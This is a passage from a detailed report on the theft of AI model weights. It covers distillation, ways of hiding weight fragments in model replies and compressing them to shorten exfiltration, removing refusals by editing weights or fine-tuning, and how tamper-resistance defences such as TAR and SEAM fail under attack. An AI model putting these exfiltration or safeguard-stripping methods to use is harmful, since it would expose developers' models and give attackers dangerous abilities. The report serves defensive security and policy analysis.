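China disputes the general accusation. After the White House made a similar one in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Reports from outside the government also support the claim about the scale of the querying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported such campaigns earlier that year.

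It is harder to judge how much the companies gained. According to the advisory, distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) summarises earlier research in which models trained only on another model's replies usually performed much worse than the original. A Chinese company that combines such replies with its own research and computing may do considerably better than the copies in these experiments. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation can still give a rival useful abilities without the safety measures that came with them.

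Protecting the weights doesn't stop distillation, because the copier trains a model on replies that the provider sends to its customers. Providers have to recognise which customers are copying. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, including accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks. They also suggest giving suspected copiers shorter reasoning or a weaker model without telling them, which would be unfair to any honest customer misidentified as a copier.

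### Capping the data that leaves

An intruder who has reached the weights over a network still has to get terabytes of data out. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a server or data centre. It can slow the copying enough to give somebody time to notice, but it can't make theft impossible if the server also has to send replies to customers.

Let M be the size of the model, B the amount of stolen data that the thief can hide in outgoing traffic each day, and c the factor by which the thief compresses the weights. Copying them takes

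T = M / (cB)

days. If the defender has the same chance p of discovering the thief on each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability

(1 − p)^T.

Suppose a thief smuggles out a 1-terabyte model at 20 gigabytes a day. Without compression, the copy takes 50 days. If the chance of detection is 2% a day, the thief succeeds 36% of the time. Compressing the weights 16-fold cuts the copying time to about 3 days and raises the chance of success to 94%. A defender could cancel out this compression by cutting the covert traffic 16-fold, to 1.25 gigabytes a day.

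Brown and colleagues apply an equivalent formula to a more detailed scenario. Their thief has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't physically remove a drive. Instead, the thief creates fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the model's replies to those accounts. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 3.6 terabytes. At the top of the ranges they consider, the thief has 200,000 accounts and can hide data in a tenth of each reply. These figures give the following copying times.

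| What each account receives daily | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output matters at least as much as compression. With text alone and a daily detection chance of 0.1%, the uncompressed theft would almost certainly fail, while the compressed one would succeed 83% of the time. The theft times of a few hours or minutes are much less believable, because the calculation assumes the same daily chance of detection however fast the data moves. The paper acknowledges this limitation. It suggests separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images, sound and video, so that the language model's servers need to send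 out only text.

### How far weights and replies compress

Companies usually compress models two- to fourfold so that they run faster. A thief can compress a model further, because it doesn't have to work until the thief has repaired it. Brown and colleagues grouped similar pieces of the weights, replaced each piece with an entry from a small shared table, and later retrained the damaged model.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Storing about 1.15 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16 lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, from 56.5% to 54.9%. They describe this as 16-fold compression, though these figures give about 14-fold. The retraining used to repair the compressed model took 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text on which Alibaba had trained the original. Random weights given the same retraining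 scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file had kept useful information from the original.

The results for the larger Qwen2-7B were worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter, and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. The retraining in this test used only a twentieth as much text, so more retraining might have recovered some of the loss. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, the method did about as well as an existing one that companies can use to run models. It was clearly better only at the most extreme setting.

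The paper's highest figure, a 160-fold compression of the larger Meta model Llama-3-70B, is still a conjecture because it is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Nobody repaired that model and tested whether it could still answer questions. The 16-fold result is good evidence that a thief can compress weights more than a company normally would.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Another method kept rearranging the weights so that pieces taken on different days would not fit together, but a thief can undo much of the rearrangement mathematically. Watermarking, which hides a record of the time and place of each copy in the weights, worked better. The record survived a short period of further training, but the researchers did not test it against someone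 trying to remove it. A watermark doesn't prevent a leak, but it can help a developer prove where a leaked copy came from.

Defenders can use compression too. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that a model's replies are generally easier to compress than its weights. If the sender and receiver have the same small language model, the sender needs to transmit only what that model would not have predicted. Using small models adapted to different topics, the researchers losslessly compressed chat text to about a tenth of its original size. They reduced it further by asking the model to rewrite an answer more concisely before compressing it.

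A provider that compresses its replies tenfold can lower its egress limit tenfold without sending customers less text. In the 1-terabyte example, this would cut the covert traffic from 20 gigabytes a day to 2, if the thief could still hide data in the same share of the provider's traffic. A thief who compressed the weights 16-fold would then need 31 days and succeed 53% of the time, so the provider's compression would offset much of the thief's.

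Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much tighter limit. A weak model drafts an answer and asks a strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the strong model sends back only ten bits, one for each answer. Depending on the test, the weak model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had previously failed but a stronger model had solved. In principle, a developer could keep its best model behind such a limit and let the weaker model write to customers.

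However, much of that improvement came from the weak model checking its own work. On one set of programming problems, it recovered 38% with the strong model's answers and 36% when it answered its own questions. The strong model was also given the correct solution, which it would not have in real use. Ordinary text compression is a much firmer basis for a tighter limit than this result.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. Compressing text outputs weakens the objection about normal use. The SL5 draft would enforce the cap in hardware, so that it holds even if a thief controls the software undetected. The draft notes that this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A cap on network traffic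 also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

### Confidential computing and checks on replies

Encrypting stored weights protects them until the model runs. The processor then needs them decrypted, and an intruder who controls the server may be able to read them. Confidential computing uses protected areas of a chip to prevent this. Before the chip receives the key to the weights, it produces a signed statement of its identity and the code it is running. If the statement matches what the developer approved, the chip gets the key and decrypts the weights in memory that neither the rest of the computer nor its administrator can read.

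The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though RAND said in mid-2024 that it was not ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some protections of the AI processor depend on a separate central processor. Vendors also don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical tampering with the chip. Chip makers take years to fix such weaknesses, so developers need to ask for changes long in advance.

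An attacker might also misuse the approved code by running operations that are each harmless and authorised in a sequence that sends the weights out. According to the draft, current systems have no mechanism against this. One solution would be to allow only fixed bundles of operations that the developer has checked as a whole, though this would make the engineering more complicated.

Another defence, known as inference verification, is to check replies for hidden data. The provider can rerun a sample of customers' requests on a separate, trusted machine and compare the results. If an intruder has changed a reply's wording to carry pieces of the weights, the two versions should differ. Brown and colleagues mention this as a way to make hiding data harder when the provider also limits uploads.

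The check can't require an exact match because, as Rinberg and colleagues explain, the same model can give different outputs due to differences in hardware, small rounding errors, or how the server groups its requests. A patient thief could hide a little data in the variation the provider has to tolerate, so an egress limit is still necessary to stop the thief from eventually extracting the whole model.

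### Legal duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately and to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers who sign it can meet these duties. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, and choose measures to match. For unreleased weights, these measures include controlling access and encrypting stored copies. The code does not require a particular RAND security level.

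The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model, which fits Rescorla's view that a thief gains little by stealing such a model. A signatory that learns of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including weight theft, must send a first report within five days.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The law lets developers decide how strong that protection should be, but the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow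 the published framework.

SB 53 is much narrower on reporting theft. Developers generally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief could therefore copy a leading model and use it for months before this rule required the developer to tell California.

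## What an attacker can do with a copy of the weights

An attacker with a copy of the weights can run the model privately, remove its refusals, train it for a harmful task, search it for private data, study it for weaknesses or pass it on. Each of these needs something besides the weights, and some gain the attacker much less than others.

### Running the model unobserved

A thief needs suitable computers and serving software to run the model. They can then use it privately, where the developer can't monitor them, ban them or apply later fixes to the copy.

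Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it as privately as someone who steals a model's weights, so open-weight models are the best guide to how people would use a stolen one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers' interest in GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that attackers can fine-tune against specific targets.

This privacy also makes misuse hard to measure, and nobody knows how common it is. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, has only anecdotes, such as a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing.

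A stolen copy does not receive the developer's later updates, so it gradually falls behind the newer versions that customers use unless the thief can improve it.

### Removing its refusals

Someone who has the weights can cheaply train or edit out a model's refusals, although developers are working on training meant to survive such tampering. Many people have already done this to open-weight models. According to WYSU, Hugging Face lists over 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose refusals someone has edited out of the weights, compared with about 600 in 2024. These figures count listings, and WYSU cites no study for them. It credits NCITE, a terrorism research centre supported by the US government, with finding that abliterated models outnumber those altered by other methods.

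*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the most detailed research count, with 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with removing safeguards, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 are original models, 8,164 are compressed copies, and the rest are datasets for harmful training or blends of several models. The total is higher than NPR's partly because it covers every method of removal and includes the copies.

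An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models. The two studies searched and classified models differently, so the small difference between their totals doesn't show that growth had almost stopped. The trend within the 10a Labs data is more reliable. People published about 89 original models a month until a new tool automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of people or groups producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

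These models answer harmful requests. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails on the abliterated models it tested. When NCITE (2026) demonstrated uncensored models to members of Congress, one congressman asked how to kidnap a colleague and got an answer in under three seconds. But the number of models is a weak measure of harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects that use uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The others could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

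A thief could probably adapt the same techniques to a stolen model, though an unfamiliar design might take more work.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still carry them out badly. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much more dangerous an attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. A capable attacker who stole a model's weights would be in much the same position.

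The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads a model to succeed at a task. They trained one version only to stop refusing. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. For biology, they also trained the model on specialist material and on using a web browser, and for cybersecurity, on 264 practice hacking challenges.

The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, errors in experimental procedures and the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a non-refusing version of its hosted model o3. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The fine-tuned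 model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too early.

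An attacker could also let the model retry a task until it succeeds. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone using their own machines to search published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a company's live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" risk threshold in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI then released gpt-oss-120b.

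The study is good evidence about gpt-oss, but it doesn't establish a general limit on what fine-tuning can do. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their harness simple, so a determined attacker might get further. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so a thief would depend heavily on what the stolen model could already do.

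Further training can sometimes add much more. According to the model card for Z.ai's latest model, GLM-5.3, all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in turning software flaws into working attacks, the number solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130. Few thieves have the expertise of a leading AI company, but a state or a rival developer might.

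### What later open-weight releases have tested

Most developers have not followed OpenAI's example closely. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and reviews 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

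Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, had more thorough testing. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests by four outside organisations and lists adversarial fine-tuning among the company's other checks. NVIDIA adds that the evaluations included versions of the model with refusals suppressed, to estimate what it could do without its safeguards. The outside testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow.

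Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss and acknowledge a weakness in it. If each developer checks only that its model is not much more dangerous than the last one released, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even though no single release adds much danger.

Z.ai's safety record is mixed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, and that Z.ai published no safety framework for it. Z.ai then delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. An AI governance researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. The model card details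 GLM-5.3's hacking scores but reports no test of malicious fine-tuning.

Governments now do some of this testing. The British and American AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

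### Private data and weaknesses in the live agent

Language models can memorise and repeat parts of their training text, especially passages that appear many times. A thief with the weights can search for such passages with no limit on requests. The thief can also see the exact probability the model assigns to a given piece of text, which a chat interface normally hides.

Suppose the online shop fine-tuned an open-weight model on old support conversations. A thief could compare the probabilities that the shop's version and the public original assign to a sentence about a particular customer. If the shop's version assigns a much higher probability, the sentence may well have come from the conversations. The thief will usually recover only fragments, and may struggle to tell a real address from a made-up one. The shop's order database is not in the weights unless the shop trained the model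 on it.

An attacker can also use a copy to practise attacks. They can examine the model's internal calculations and try any number of inputs without risking a ban. An input that makes the copy ignore its instructions has a good chance of working on the same model in the live agent. However, the live agent has its own system prompt, filters and permission checks, and the developer may have retrained the model since the theft. The attacker therefore still has to test the attack on the live agent, where someone may notice.

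If the shop's agent runs on an unmodified open-weight model, any customer can practise this way, but they would still need write access to change the agent's own weights.

### Selling or publishing the copy

A thief could sell the weights, charge people to use the model, or post the weights online for free. Criminals already charge for access to models they did not build. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious AI services, found that vendors often built their product around an uncensored model. But Axios suggests that hackers could use GLM-5.2 instead of buying such products. A stolen model would probably fetch a high price only if it were clearly better than the free ones.

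Publishing the weights would make the theft almost impossible to reverse. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original uncensored model 2.4 times on average, usually in a form that runs on ordinary hardware. Three accounts made 52% of these copies. Deleting the original upload does not remove the copies on other accounts and platforms. Hugging Face had flagged only about 17% of the uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* as violating its content policy. Theft would give a developer stronger grounds for requesting removal than content alone, but the developer would still have to find every copy.

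A very large stolen model would spread more slowly than these figures imply. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on many laptops. Leading models are far larger, so most people who downloaded one could not run it at home.

Anyone using a leaked model also has to trust whoever leaked it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an Alibaba model that, when triggered, made it hand over a software project's credentials. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before using it, but a thief can't sign an altered model in the developer's name.

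### What the weights do not supply

To run the stolen model as an agent, the thief can use a harness made by someone else. Z.ai, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Code to test GLM-5.3 on several benchmarks. The thief must also supply live tools, such as a browser, email accounts or access to a target's network. These tools can make a big difference, as the browser did in OpenAI's biology tests. The weights also don't include the deployer's current data or keys.

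Computing power is the largest expense. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

One trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1 terabyte. AI models of this size run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. Nvidia's B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need six of them. The table assumes a rental price of 5 dollars per chip per hour. Actual prices vary between providers and over time, and the cost changes in proportion.

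| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | B200 chips | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 12 | $43,200 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 6 | $21,600 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 3 | $10,800 |

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and providers commonly rent these chips in servers of eight. An eight-chip server would cost 40 dollars an hour at the assumed price, or 28,800 dollars for 30 days. RAND's OC2 attacker, a lone professional with 10,000 dollars, could rent one for about ten days, and an OC3 group with a million dollars could rent one for almost three years. Running thousands of agents at once would take many such servers, and fine-tuning on the scale OpenAI assumed would cost millions more.

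An attacker can do a lot of damage with a large model for much less than a month's rent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, about three quarters as many as the model in the example, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly 1,000 dollars each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The cost of computing won't stop an organised criminal group, though it may stop a hobbyist.

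### How far public models lag behind

Rescorla's view that a thief gains little depends on how close the best open-weight models are to the stolen one. Recent estimates of the gap range from about four to ten months.

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months between closed models and open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. In May 2026, it had estimated the gap in general ability at four months.

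*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail closed models by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the larger estimate may be a better guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks.

A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had caught up with a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the comparison's general index, but the best closed model had already reached 60. CAISI, the American institute, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

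The difference is especially clear in the later stages of an attack. According to Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is slightly ahead of leading closed models on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. But on ExploitGym, the best closed model in the comparison solved 293 tasks within six hours, more than twice GLM-5.3's 130. TechInformed reports that on a related test, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, while the best comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. The agencies had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for this test, so those models' results resemble what a thief with the weights could get.

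### A frontier developer and an online shop

For a frontier developer, the danger depends a great deal on the age of the stolen model. If public models lag by L months and a thief takes a model a months after its release, the thief's lead lasts roughly

L − a

months. With a lag of six months, a model stolen on its release day gives the thief a six-month lead, and one stolen four months later gives two. A model stolen three months before release gives nine. This calculation assumes a steady lag, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps in hacking ability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model.

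Theft of the newest weights could be dangerous even if closed models have only a short lead over open-weight ones. AISI describes that gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A theft would take away that time and give the attacker the best abilities with the freedom of an open-weight model. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its test. A thief could remove those refusals. Rescorla's argument is therefore weakest for a developer's newest and unreleased models, which need the strongest protection.

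If the online shop instead runs a lightly fine-tuned open-weight model, the original is already public. A copy of the shop's version mainly gives the attacker whatever the fine-tuning put into the weights, such as customers' personal details or confidential rules for settling complaints.

The shop can reduce this risk by removing names, addresses and payment details from conversations before training on them. It can also keep facts about customers in the database, where the agent can look them up and the shop can restrict access to them or delete them. A stolen copy of the weights would then mostly reveal how the shop writes to its customers.

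## Safeguards that stay in the weights after theft

A frontier developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, just as the online shop can remove customers' details before training. It can also train the model to resist tampering, or keep the weights in a form that runs only with an authorised key. These safeguards are part of the stolen file, whereas filters and monitoring remain on the developer's servers. Supplying a filter with the weights doesn't help much because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out, whoever runs the model can easily switch the filter off.

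A developer has to finish any safeguard in the weights before the theft. The thief can then study it, choose the training data and method, train for as long as they like, and go back to the original file if an attempt fails. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make this harder. Ordinary refusals are easy to remove because the weights still contain the knowledge that the model refuses to share. If that knowledge is missing, the thief has to teach it to the model, which takes suitable data and some expertise.

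### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to test whether removing text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data would leave a lasting gap in their knowledge.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the sensitive topics. About 92% contain too few of these terms to raise concern and go straight into the training data. A classifier then reads the rest and discards those it scores as dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

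The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text. For a strongly filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged (8 to 9% of the total). For a more lightly filtered model, they used the classifier during the last 50 billion tokens so that more harmless biology stayed in the training data.

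The researchers measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on expert knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, so they removed questions that other models could guess without reading them. In another version, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

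The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The researchers mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. The two methods worked about equally well before tampering. Under fine-tuning, filtering lasted more than ten times as long, and circuit breaking failed quickly even when the new text was ordinary Wikipedia articles.

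Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. An agent with a search tool could find such text itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could use the same tool, so the model adds little here. That may underestimate how much the model helps by combining what it finds. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody seems to have tested whether a large model ignorant of a field searches it less well than a knowledgeable one, as a human novice would. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

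Filtering training data can remove precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it has done little to stop toxic language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and that it is unclear whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. Filtering may therefore help least with hacking, one of the fields in which a stolen leading model has a clear advantage over public ones.

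The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, but this did not work reliably and often raised the filtered models' scores. Their main result is the best evidence so far for a lasting safeguard, but it comes from the team that built the filter. The models were also small and weaker than others of their size. A larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the data left after filtering.

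O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer that hosts its model could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when serving trusted customers. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, while other defences can start from a finished model. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) divides fifteen of these defences into two strategies. One is meant to prevent the model from learning harmful behaviour, and the other lets it learn but is meant to make the learning ruin its general abilities. An attacker usually wants a model that is both harmful and useful, so either strategy would be enough if it worked.

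TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, uses the first strategy. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals or scrambled knowledge. In each round of training, they simulate a short fine-tuning attack, measure how far it succeeded, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, TAR minimises

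a × R(attack(θ)) + b × U(θ).

Here θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack. R measures the attack's success, averaged over several attacks, and U measures the loss of ordinary ability. The numbers a and b set the balance between R and U.

The choice of R mattered a lot. When R was designed simply to increase the attacker's errors, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about what text should come next worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated attack from beginning to end.

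TAR lowered the score of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 28.1%, where guessing gives 25%. Across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most lasting 500 steps, the average score after the attack was 35.2%. The attacks raised the score of a model treated with RMU, an earlier method of unlearning (training a model to lose specific knowledge), from 31.2% back to 64.9%.

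TAR lowered the model's score on general knowledge outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not used in its training.

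SEAM uses the second strategy. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights most quickly improves the model's performance on the training examples. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train the model until the gradient for harmful examples, g_h, points away from the gradient for ordinary tasks, g_b. They do this by lowering the cosine similarity of the two,

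cos(g_h, g_b) = (g_h · g_b) / (|g_h| |g_b|),

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. If they are opposite, each step towards harmful answers is also a step towards doing ordinary tasks badly. SEAM also raises the model's initial error on harmful examples, so that an attack needs more steps and does more damage. A third part of the training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helps to keep it useful.

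The training used 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples, and the tests covered five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Wang, Zhu and Wang report that weak attacks left the models largely harmless and strong ones made them unusable. However, a thief who makes one copy unusable still has the original file and can try another method.

### How these defences did in later tests

Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples. Casper and colleagues found that in tests by other researchers, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Zloczower and colleagues summarise an earlier retest of TAR and another defence, which overturned the original conclusions by changing details such as the random seed, the training schedule or the data.

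Zloczower and colleagues varied only how long the attacker trains. They applied six defences, not including TAR or SEAM, to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the set three times. The model became more harmful in all 72 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, and the smallest increase was 0.022. With the most aggressive training setting on Llama-3.1-8B, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after fine-tuning, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

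One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 on the Zephyr model throughout the attack, but it had cut the model's score on ordinary tasks from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. VAA did not withstand the attack on the other three models.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched more widely for successful attacks. It tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each combination, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's exam score by no more than a tenth. Every model reached a harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the TAR model's exam score was about 18% even before tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

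*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) showed that an attacker may not need fine-tuning. The paper tested two well-known classes of attack, one that edits the weights directly to suppress refusals and one that controls how the model's reply begins. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three benchmarks.

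| Benchmark | Model | Before an attack | Controlled reply | Edited weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Ordinary | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
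| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM makes a model collapse when someone trains it on harmful examples. An attack that edited the weights without such training defeated SEAM almost completely on two of the benchmarks. It left the model's general abilities nearly intact, lowering its MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

TAR did better, but perhaps partly because the TAR model was less capable. It scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model. TAR's HarmBench result is also doubtful, because the paper gives a success rate of 33% in its main comparison and 77% elsewhere for what should be the same test. For AdvBench, the two figures are 62% and 68%.

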